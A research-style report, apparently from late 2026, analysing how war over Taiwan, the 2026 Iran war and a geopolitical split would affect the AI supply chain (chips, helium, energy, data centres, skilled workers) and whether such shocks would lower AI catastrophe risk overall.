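# Would AI be safer after a major war or a geopolitical split? Supply chains, risk and resilience

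## What could war or a split do to the AI industry, and what would "safer" mean?

The artificial intelligence (AI) industry depends heavily on physical equipment. Developers train frontier models, the most capable systems of their time, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, and need still more to serve users. Most of those processors come from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines from one Dutch company. The chips also need memory from three other companies, and running the finished hardware takes a great deal of electricity and skilled staff. A war that disrupted these supplies could cripple the industry, and a lasting division of the world into rival blocs (a "split" for short) could divide it in two.

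Some people who worry about AI catastrophes suspect that a major war or geopolitical split would make the world safer from AI, and others expect the reverse. Who is right depends partly on what the war or split disrupts and partly on what "safer" means.

The AI supply chain here means the chips, the machines and materials used to make them, and the data centres, electricity and skilled people needed to build and run AI systems. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, also counts data, software and the models themselves, but warns that a broad definition blurs priorities and a narrow one misses risks. The physical definition works better for a question about war, because a missile can destroy a factory but not a file that exists in thousands of copies.

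### The supply chain, step by step

AI chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD employ tens of thousands of people and take a year or longer to produce a cutting-edge design, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the US think tank IAPS. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, estimates that by late 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips sold and over 66% of the AI computing power ("compute") in use. Google came second, and China's Huawei made roughly 6% of the chips in 2025. Nvidia's lead may have narrowed since. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total compute of the previous quarter's shipments, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

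Factories make chips by printing circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns, with features smaller than a virus, require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. EUV lithography is therefore a chokepoint, a step that so few suppliers can perform that losing them stops the rest of the process.

The factories themselves, called fabs, are the next chokepoint. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC held a record 72.5% of the market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, by the research firm TrendForce's count in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, as 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高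 市占72.5%稱王*, reported from the same data. These shares cover chips of every kind, so they understate TSMC's hold on AI. (A lower figure of 44% also circulates. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, forecast it for a wider market that includes companies making their own chips.)

Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that feed data to the processor. SamMobile (2026) reported that SK Hynix of South Korea had 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. The bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. The estimate is based on export statistics rather than company accounts, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Either way, South Korea supplies about four fifths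 of the world's HBM.

The memory then goes to TSMC for packaging, which joins it to the processor. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that four American designers take 80–85% of TSMC's CoWoS output. The same four used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge processor wafers in 2024 and 2025. In a shortage, AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but they could gain little packaging or HBM by outbidding other industries because almost all of it already goes to AI.

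Other companies, many of them also Taiwanese, build the packaged chips into servers. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply chain partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. AMD's rival system depends on Taiwanese firms such as Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Of all the AI compute sold since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on data centres in 2026, or about 2% of US economic output. The compute sold each quarter has been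 doubling every nine months, and at that pace roughly half of all the AI compute ever sold is less than nine months old.

Electricity has no dominant supplier. The grids that AI data centres use are fed by thousands of power plants, so losing any one of them would not stop the industry. By late 2025 these data centres had tens of gigawatts of power capacity, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* treats energy and transmission as the main limit on new data centres outside China, whereas a December 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. This disagreement is about how fast the industry can grow, which matters less in a war than the number of plants supplying it.

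Skilled people are the last link in the supply chain, and the one for which each country's share is hardest to estimate. JPMorganChase judges that the United States leads in frontier models and in deploying advanced compute, but that China has a large pool of capable AI engineers.

### Four ways to break it

The mildest scenario is a regional war that disrupts one link in the supply chain. The 2026 war in Iran, for example, threatened shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for the Gulf's oil and gas. Epoch AI judged in April that even a prolonged crisis there would probably not derail the growth of compute, though it could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. A war like this puts energy, money and local data centres at risk but does not damage the fabs.

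A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would be far worse for the industry, because it would disrupt chip fabrication, packaging and much of server assembly at the same time. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes a Taiwanese chip industry of more than 300 companies, spanning design to final testing. Suppliers outside Taiwan would also be affected. South Korea could keep making HBM, but much of it could not be packaged without TSMC. Chips already installed in American data centres would keep running.

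Fabs that sit idle during a blockade might restart when it lifts. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that in a shooting war, one side or the other would probably destroy much of Taiwan's manufacturing, and that China would struggle to win the cooperation of TSMC's engineers even if it took the island. It also predicts that everyone would lose Taiwanese chips, while China's own fabs would suffer less. China's AI chip production could suffer less than America's even if its economy suffers more. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States, but this figure describes damage to the wider economy, because Epoch AI traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

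In a general war between great powers, every link in the supply chain is a possible target, including ASML's plants, the Korean memory makers and the data centres. The data centres are fairly easy to find, and 86 sites hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. AI might also be a reason for the attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state which sees a rival close to dominance through AI has reason to sabotage the rival's project or strike its data centres. A nuclear war could also take down the power grids and kill many of the people who know how to build and run these facilities.

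A split without war would cut trade between the links in the supply chain without destroying the links themselves. China would lose what remains of its access to TSMC's fabs, foreign HBM and advanced chipmaking machines. The other bloc would lose Chinese raw materials, magnets and batteries. Models, research and people would stop moving freely between the two. Rhodium Group considers China the only country with a credible path to supplying nearly everything itself. The United States and its partners depend on one another, so they could withstand a break with China better than a break among themselves. For now, though, China would have far less compute than the other bloc. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026.

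One of these scenarios can lead to another. A war over Taiwan could grow into a general war, and either war would probably result in a split.

### Which risks?

Three dangers matter here when they are severe enough to cause mass death or permanently take away people's say over their future. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and people cannot stop them. The second is misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The third is a seizure of power, in which a government, company or faction uses its control of AI to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues call the international version a "strategic monopoly" on power, and warn that AI surveillance could keep a totalitarian regime in place permanently.

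These risks are better assessed separately than as a single "AI risk", because they depend on different things. Loss of control depends mostly on how capable the most advanced systems are and how carefully their developers work. Misuse depends on what individuals and small groups can obtain, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The danger of a seizure of power grows with the gap between the leader and everyone else. One shock can therefore raise some of these risks while lowering others. If Taiwan's fabs were destroyed, the most advanced systems would improve more slowly, but open-weight models that people had already downloaded would still work, and whoever owned the most surviving chips might gain a lead that nobody could close.

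### Risk per year and total risk

A war that slows AI down almost certainly lowers the risk from new frontier systems in the following year. Whether it lowers the risk over the whole development of advanced AI is much less clear. If $p_t$ is the chance of a catastrophe in year $t$, given that none has happened before, the total risk over $n$ years is

$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the danger comes from one step, building the first AI that people could not stop if it went wrong. If developers are likely to take that step in the next ten years, and the risk is 1% a year, the total risk is 9.6%. If a war wrecks the chip fabs and the same step is spread over twenty years at 0.5% a year, the annual risk halves but the total is still 9.5%. Reducing the total requires making the step itself less dangerous, for example by using the extra time for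 safety research. If the war leaves developers more reckless, the total rises.

Other risks build up for as long as a condition lasts. Suppose misuse carries a risk of 0.5% a year until society has good defences against engineered viruses and automated hacking. If the defences take ten years, the total risk is 4.9%. If a war delays them by another ten, it is 9.5%, even though the annual risk stays the same.

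A delay that leaves the total risk unchanged still has some value, because people get to live through the extra years. But it also postpones whatever good AI would have done, for instance in medicine.

### Safer is not the same as better

The claim that AI would be safer after a war concerns only one kind of risk, so it doesn't imply that the war would be good on balance. A person can believe that losing Taiwan's fabs would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe and still think the war a disaster. Deaths are close to certain once a war starts, whereas the benefit is a change in a probability that nobody knows how to measure. Governments could also agree to slow AI down without killing anyone, so even someone who badly wants a delay should compare the war with an agreement as well as with doing nothing.

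There is another reason to count the war's deaths separately from AI risk, which is best measured as the chance that AI causes a catastrophe for the survivors. If AI risk instead meant the number of people AI is expected to kill, a nuclear war that killed half of humanity would halve it simply by leaving fewer people to kill, and it would be absurd to call that safer.

People have argued before for attacking now because the world would be safer afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

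Intuitions conflict on whether a war or split would reduce the risk from AI itself. Fewer chips mean slower progress and more time to learn how to control AI, and a divided industry might keep any one group from dominating the technology. But frightened governments cut corners, rivals who have stopped talking cannot agree on limits, and the AI projects most likely to survive a war are the ones that armies want. Chips or chip-making ability might also accumulate unused and allow a sudden jump in AI progress once development resumes.

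## What have recent wars done to data centres, chip materials, energy and skilled people?

The 2026 Iran war was the first to disrupt several parts of the AI supply chain at once. It began in late February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iranian drones then damaged commercial data centres in the Gulf. The fighting also cut off much of the world's helium, which chip factories need, and natural gas that Taiwan burns for electricity. AI chip production still grew. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza provide further evidence, about neon, another gas used in chipmaking, and about what happens when skilled workers emigrate or join the army.

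### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A strike near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, damaged it. Kahn reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) that these were probably the first air strikes aimed at data centres. One of the UAE sites caught fire, and 404 Media reported that the fire department shut off its mains power and generators while fighting the blaze. AWS said the strikes caused structural damage and cut off power, and that water from the firefighting did further damage.

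Cloud companies normally protect customers from local accidents by dividing each region into "availability zones", separate data centres that can take over from one another. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, so backup plans that relied on several zones in one region failed. AWS's computing, storage and database services broke down, and banks, payment systems, delivery apps and business software across the region went down with them.

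AWS warned from the start that recovery would be slow. At the end of April, 37 of its services in the UAE were still disrupted and it expected repairs to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, taking the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover any data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, almost a year after the attack (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026).

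Customers recovered much faster than the data centres. AWS had urged them to move their work to regions outside the conflict, and most did so by restoring backups or copying whatever data they could still reach, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The data that AWS could not recover had been kept in one place.

Governments that want control over their data often prefer to keep it within their own borders. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank, presents the strikes as a challenge to that policy, because a cloud company with sites in many countries can offer resilience that no single territory can. It cites Ukraine, which expanded its digital public services under Russian bombardment, and Estonia, which keeps copies of state data in a "data embassy" abroad. But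 RUSI points out that if American technology companies are themselves targets, a government that relies on them may be exposed to those companies' enemies. The government may also need new laws before it can move essential services abroad in an emergency.

The case for keeping copies of ordinary data in several countries still looks strong, because copies cost little and the loss in Bahrain was permanent. But copies are useful only while people can reach them. Kahn notes that seventeen undersea cables run through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa, so a wider war could cut a country off from intact backups.

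AI work is harder to move than a bank's records. A model's owner can keep copies anywhere, but running the model requires AI chips, and few of those are idle. An AI company that lost a large site could therefore still have its model but nowhere to run it. The strikes of 1 March did not cause this problem on a scale that mattered to the industry, because the damaged sites were general cloud facilities and probably held a tiny share of the world's AI chips. Even the 86 large sites that together hold 44% of the world's AI compute average only about 0.5% each. Losing three of them would remove about 1.5%, roughly what the industry has been adding every week.

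### Why would Iran attack data centres?

RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose. Iranian drones had struck other Gulf targets fairly precisely, and an Iranian news agency later published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

RUSI offers three explanations for Iran's attacks, all of which could be true. First, Iran may have wanted to cause economic harm. The Gulf states have attracted technology companies by seeming peaceful and neutral, and attacks damage that reputation. Hitting an American technology company might also hurt the US stock market. Second, Iran may have wanted to damage its enemies' military computing, or at least learn something about it. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including an AI model for intelligence, but RUSI doubts that Iran knew whether these particular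 sites did military work. Third, Iran may have wanted disruption for its own sake, because people notice a war when they cannot pay for things.

How to protect data centres depends on which explanation is right. If Iran was targeting military computing, cloud companies could make civilian sites safer by keeping military work out of them and proving it. That would do little good if Iran wanted to frighten investors or the public, because a famous company's data centre would be worth attacking whatever it was running.

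Data centres are also easy to disable. Their fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders on the ground, and much of the cooling and power equipment stands outdoors. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, says that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site fully offline. The largest AI sites have the same weakness. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that new ones in the Middle East might need missile defence.

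### The helium shock

Chipmaking produces heat that can ruin a wafer, and helium carries heat away better than other gases without reacting with anything. Fabs use it to cool EUV lithography machines and in etching, the step that carves circuit patterns into the wafer. About 40–50% of the machines in a fab need helium, across hundreds of steps, according to an executive at the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor quoted in 凤凰网's *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026). Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) explains that most of these uses have no affordable substitute.

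Companies obtain helium as a by-product of natural gas, so a war that disrupts gas production can also disrupt the helium supply. Qatar's Ras Laffan complex, which processes gas for export, produced about 30% of the world's helium until Iran attacked it and production stopped. Gnana (2026) reports in *Qatar LNG won't return to normal when Hormuz reopens, executives say* that about 17% of Qatar's capacity for liquefied natural gas (LNG) was offline in September. But Qatar's gas exports were still severely disrupted in October because few tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. QatarEnergy could have brought its undamaged plants back to full output within a month, a source told Reuters in June. Qatar expects a full recovery to take at least three years.

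Taiwan was in the worst position of any major buyer. Hsiao found in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026) that its chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Years of growing demand had made the supply chain more fragile, but the chipmakers' results before the war would have shown little sign of it.

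Stockpiles could not have carried them for long. Liquid helium slowly boils away, and the insulated containers that carry it hold it for only about six weeks. If a fab has enough helium for $S$ days and a fraction $f$ of its normal supply keeps arriving, the stock lasts

$$T = \frac{S}{1-f}$$

days. Suppose, for illustration, that a Taiwanese fab had 60 days' worth and lost 88% of its supply. It would run out after 68 days. If it found replacements for half of what it had lost, it would last 136 days, and if it replaced all of it, the stock would never run out. The size of the stockpile matters less than how quickly buyers can find another seller before it is gone.

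By mid-July, East Asia's three big chipmaking economies outside China (Taiwan, South Korea and Japan) were each buying more helium and other noble gases from the United States than from anywhere else, according to Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. American helium exports rose 70% after the war began, and some suppliers drew on reserves in deep underground caverns. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas company, raised its helium prices by more than 30% on average from July. By October the spot price had tripled to between $600 and $1,200 per thousand cubic feet, still well below an earlier peak of over $2,000.

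China began building a helium reserve in June and temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July, which suggested that it expected the shortage to last, according to *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026). China imports most of its helium, so the ban probably did little to reduce supply elsewhere. If a large exporter had banned exports, efforts to replace Qatari helium could have failed.

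Wang (2026) warns in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that the chipmakers have replaced one dominant supplier with another. 凤凰网 reports that most American helium comes from one plant in Wyoming, and the US government sold its national helium reserve in 2024. But if the world split into blocs, Taiwan and South Korea would be better off depending on an ally than on a supplier that ships through the Strait of Hormuz.

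### What happened to chip production?

In the first months of the war, forecasts of how the helium shortage would affect chipmakers varied widely. In early March SK Hynix told Reuters there was "almost no chance" that it would be affected, because it had several suppliers and enough helium in stock. At the end of the month Hutcheson (2026) judged in *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect* that the loss of Qatari helium would most likely be a "nothing burger" for chip sales. By June Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was warning that helium was an overlooked bottleneck for AI chips (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*).

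The calm forecasts were right, at least through the autumn. TSMC's third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion, 16% more than in the second quarter and above the top of its forecast. It raised its growth forecast for the year from slightly over 40% to about 44%, as 张 reported in *台积电法说会*. Profit reached a record, though the gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points to 66.4%. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes that fall to TSMC's newest manufacturing process, not to the cost of materials. In November a chemist who follows the helium market told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant.

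Revenue is an imperfect measure of output because it can rise with prices. Epoch AI's count of Broadcom's shipments is more direct, and the total compute in them doubled between the second and third quarters. Samsung and SK Hynix sold an estimated $16.3 billion of HBM in the third quarter, but this is weaker evidence of how many chips they made because strong demand had also pushed up memory prices. Neither company appears to have suffered a broad stoppage, since Wang's report at the end of July found none in South Korea, Taiwan or Japan.

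Hutcheson based his forecast on nine past disasters in the chip industry, one of which destroyed half the world's capacity for a packaging material. In the twelve months after each disaster, sales and the number of chips sold were, on average, slightly above their five-year moving averages. He credits the industry's supply managers, who rush to secure materials when they expect a shortage.

That record is less reassuring than it seems. It covers only nine cases, and Hutcheson admits that the monthly variations could be noise. His benchmark is a five-year *centred* average, which includes two and a half years after each disaster. A lasting fall in sales would lower the benchmark too, so the method might miss a long slump, though it can detect a sudden drop.

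A better reason to have expected a mild effect is that chipmakers can outbid most other helium buyers. Chips are worth far more than the helium used to make them, and other users can cope with less. Hospitals can adapt MRI scanners to recycle helium, and people can do without party balloons. A shortage of HBM or advanced packaging could not be eased in this way, because almost all of the supply already goes to AI.

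It's impossible to know how many more chips TSMC would have made without this regional war, but the war did little or nothing to slow AI down and leave more time for safety research.

### Taiwan's gas and electricity

Taiwan's electricity looked more fragile than its helium supply. The island generates nearly half its power from natural gas, which it imports almost entirely by ship, and about a third of that gas came from Qatar before the war. Its storage tanks hold only a couple of weeks' supply, and the law requires at least 11 days. A long gas shortage could have forced the government to ration power, and fabs need steady power around the clock.

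Taiwan avoided blackouts. When the conflict spread to the Red Sea in late July, the government brought forward its planning for the winter but said that domestic supply remained stable, as Chuang reported in *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (2026). A month earlier, Taiwan's state oil and gas company, CPC, had hoped that Qatari gas would begin arriving again in early September. Qatar's exports were still severely disrupted in October, according to Cyprus Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026), so Taiwan must have managed for months with far less Qatari gas than usual. Gnana reports that the world had little spare LNG capacity, so Taiwan's replacement cargoes probably left less gas for buyers who could not pay as much.

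The shock affected Taiwan mainly by raising its energy costs. Taipower, the state electricity company, expected its fuel to cost over NT$120 billion ($3.77 billion) more in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (2026). The government proposed a record supplementary budget of NT$607.6 billion, nearly 70% of it for energy subsidies and investment. These sums are large for the public finances but small compared with the chip industry. Taipower's extra fuel cost for the whole island comes to about 8% of TSMC's revenue in a single quarter, so TSMC would have had strong reason to keep its fabs running even if it had paid the full amount.

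### Neon in 2022

The chip industry had faced a similar shock four years earlier. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon. Reuters reported in March 2022 that both had stopped production after Russia invaded that February. Neon is the main gas in the lasers of deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the coarser layers of advanced chips and nearly all the layers of older ones.

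Neon prices soared, but no wave of fab closures followed. Worldwide chip sales reached a record of about $574 billion in 2022, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body. Sales fell late in the year, mainly because people were buying fewer phones and computers. Chipmakers had stocks of neon, and many had looked for other suppliers after prices spiked in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. SK Hynix also developed a source in South Korea, which supplied about 40% of its neon by October 2022.

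The neon shock removed about half of world neon supply, while the helium shock removed about 30% of world helium supply. But the helium shock was harder in one way, because the loss of Qatari helium came during an AI boom, whereas falling demand for chips eased the pressure on neon in late 2022. Chip production got through both shocks, which suggests that chipmakers can replace a missing gas and were not just lucky with the timing.

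### Losing skilled people

War can take skilled people from their work by driving them abroad, drawing them into the military or killing them. There are good measurements of the first two from recent wars.

Many Russian technology workers left the country after February 2022. That December, Maksut Shadayev, Russia's minister of digital development, said that about 100,000 IT specialists were abroad, roughly 10% of those working for Russian IT companies. *Digital traces of brain drain* (Wachs, 2023) independently found a similar share by tracking the locations that software developers listed on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. By late 2022, 11.1% of the Russian developers had listed a new country, compared with 2.8% of developers in nearby countries not directly involved in the war. Another 13.2% of the Russians had hidden their location, so more may have left. Those who left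 had been more active and better connected than those who stayed, which suggests that Russia lost more than a tenth of its talent.

But workers who leave a country may stay in their industry. Shadayev also said that about 80% of the emigrants still worked for Russian companies. Others joined the AI industry elsewhere. In 2024 the Dutch parent of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, sold its Russian business and became Nebius, which rents out AI computing power from data centres in Europe and the United States. The exodus weakened Russia's technology sector, but it probably did much less to slow AI worldwide.

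Israel lost skilled workers mainly to conscription. After Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, the army called up about 300,000 reservists within days, including an estimated 10–15% of the country's high-tech workers. Nvidia has over 3,000 staff in Israel, many of whom design the networking equipment that links thousands of AI chips into one system. It told investors that November that a "substantial number" of its employees in the region had been called up, but that its supply chain for networking products had not been significantly affected. Its networking revenue grew by 51% in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

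Emigration from Israel was smaller than from Russia. The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, counted about 8,300 high-tech workers who left for a year or longer between October 2023 and July 2024, or 2.1% of the sector's workforce.

Both cases mostly concern people who write software or design hardware, who can often work anywhere with a laptop and an internet connection. Process engineers, who keep a fab's machines tuned, need a fab to do their work. If a war drove TSMC's engineers out of Taiwan, they would take much of their knowledge with them but could not use most of it without a comparable factory. Neither war killed a large share of a country's technical workforce. Bombing the cities where chip engineers live could do lasting damage of a kind that emigration and call-ups have not.

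### Would a larger war be different?

None of these wars hit a leading-edge fab. Intel's plant in Kiryat Gat, about 40 kilometres from Gaza, is probably the closest a major chip factory has come, and it kept producing after October 2023 behind some of the world's best air defences. The evidence is therefore about how well intact fabs cope when they lose suppliers. It supports optimism about regional wars that leave fabs undamaged, but is much less useful for predicting the effects of a war over Taiwan.

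In each case, there were other suppliers. Qatar produced about 30% of the world's helium and Ukraine about half of the world's neon, but other countries were willing to sell more. AWS customers could move their work to data centres outside the Gulf, which were still running. But no other chipmaker has enough capacity to take over TSMC's work, and in a general war, data centres in other regions could be targets too.

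A blockade would also rule out the remedy that worked in 2026, when Taiwan replaced Qatari helium and gas by buying from sellers farther away. With 11 days of gas in reserve, Taiwan would have to cut power use sharply within a few weeks of a complete blockade. It would probably put homes and hospitals ahead of factories, so fabs might stop production even if they were undamaged.

If bombs did destroy fabs, the AWS sites may be the best guide to the repair time, and they suggest it would be long. Six months after the strikes, Amazon, one of the world's richest companies, had still not restored service in Bahrain, although a data centre is a far simpler building than a fab and AWS could buy standard servers. Renewed danger in the region may explain part of the delay, but a war over Taiwan would bring the same danger. Fabs are slow to build even in peacetime. TSMC announced its second factory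 in Arizona in December 2022 and, after speeding up its plans, expects to start production there in the third quarter of 2027.

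## How much computing power would survive the loss of Taiwan's chip factories?

A war that stopped Taiwan's chip factories would leave most of the world's existing AI chips intact, because they are already in data centres elsewhere, mainly in the United States. The main loss would be growth. On current trends, the world's AI compute will more than double in 2027. Without Taiwan's factories, it would probably stay close to its present level for at least two years.

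### Why undamaged fabs would stop

Taiwan's fabs need a constant flow of imports. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force", because it depends on a real-time connection with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and engineering software. The historian Chris Miller agrees that the fabs could hardly keep running without imported goods and maintenance, as Hunter reported in *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions* (2023).

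Stockpiles of gases and chemicals might last for weeks, but the fabs also need foreign engineers to service the machines. ASML keeps teams at TSMC's fabs who would probably leave in a war or refuse to work for an occupier. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could also disable the EUV machines remotely if China invaded.

Restarting a fab takes time even when nothing is broken. A wafer takes about three months to go through a leading-edge fab, and a sudden stop can ruin the wafers in progress. When a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the company took more than a month to return to near-normal output. A blockade of a few weeks might therefore reduce the world's supply of AI chips by a few months' output. A long blockade would reduce it far more, because the engineers might leave and the machines would go without servicing.

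Taiwan's chip factories might not survive an invasion. Hunter describes a 2021 paper in the US Army War College's journal that proposed destroying them so that China would gain less from invading.

### What could factories elsewhere make?

American companies have few alternatives to Taiwan. As of January 2026, 94% of America's imports of graphics processors (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip) came from Taiwan, according to the consultancy Chmura. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that OpenAI also turned to TSMC to make its first in-house chip, Jalapeño.

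The best alternative is TSMC's own fab in Arizona, which has made advanced chips in volume since late 2024 and produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Hunter, predicted in 2023 that Arizona would provide only a small, single-digit percentage of TSMC's capacity. Even that share could yield many AI processors, because they use a small part of the world's advanced wafers.

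TSMC planned its Arizona fab to process 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. Nvidia's Blackwell chip contains two processor dies (pieces of silicon), and about 60 dies fit on a wafer. If two thirds of them work, each wafer yields 20 chips and the fab could supply 4.8 million chips a year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million in 2026. The real figure for Arizona would be lower, because Apple and other customers also use the fab. The fab also can't make processors for Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip, which need a finer process. Still, in an emergency, the United States could probably make a large share of the processors it needs.

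Packaging is a much tighter limit. TSMC does nearly all of its CoWoS packaging in Taiwan, and it had to send the first Blackwell wafers made in Arizona there to be packaged. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground on an Arizona plant in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. TSMC plans to build packaging plants in Arizona too. If a war began before these plants opened, the Arizona fab could make millions of processors that nobody was ready to package.

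Intel and Samsung have both leading-edge fabs and advanced packaging outside Taiwan, but their processes differ from TSMC's, so chip designers would first have to adapt their designs. For *Assessment of Vulnerability to Disruptions to the Supply of Semiconductors*, Newkirk, Samaras and colleagues asked industry experts how long this takes. One designer estimated 18 months for a complex advanced chip that stays within one company, and two to three years for a chip moving from another company's process. A manufacturing expert thought six months to a year was possible between compatible processes, but saw "no hope" if they were too different.

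Memory would be less of a problem at first, since most high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from South Korea. But SK Hynix depends on TSMC for the bottom layer of its latest generation, HBM4, so it might have to return to older designs. Shortages of cheap parts could also delay production. One expert told Newkirk and colleagues that an AI training server needs about 30,000 simple power and electronic components, and Taiwanese companies assemble many of the servers.

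American fabs also depend on China, which would probably stop supplying them in a war. More than 5% of their equipment and materials come from China, along with about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) concludes that self-sufficiency is not realistic for the US chip industry.

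Designers could get around the packaging shortage by making worse chips. Huawei already makes such chips because it can't get enough HBM. Its Ascend 950PR appears to use a slower, more common kind of memory that doesn't have to sit next to the processor. The chip is best at processing a user's prompt, which requires a lot of calculation. It is worse at generating the answer, which requires repeatedly fetching the model's parameters from memory. American companies could build similar chips in Arizona without CoWoS, though they would need time to design them.

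China's own chipmakers would keep working, but their output is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with about as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Nvidia's output that year will equal about 23 million H100s. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's processors, fits only half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC, and export controls on lithography machines will probably keep it at least that far behind until 2030. SMIC would also struggle to increase output quickly. Even in peacetime, Chinese fabs could "barely keep up" with Huawei's orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

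### A model of the world's AI compute

A simple model can combine the chips that survive with the chips that factories elsewhere could still supply. Let $C_t$ be the world's AI compute at the start of year $t$, and $N_t$ the new compute that would arrive that year in peacetime. If a fraction $d$ of existing chips fail each year, and a fraction $s$ of the expected new compute still arrives, then

$$C_{t+1} = (1-d)\,C_t + s\,N_t.$$

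Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to one H100 chip. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) put the world total at 21.3 million at the end of 2025. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which had counted more than 15 million by January 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that the total tripled during 2025, so about 14 million of the 21.3 million were added that year.

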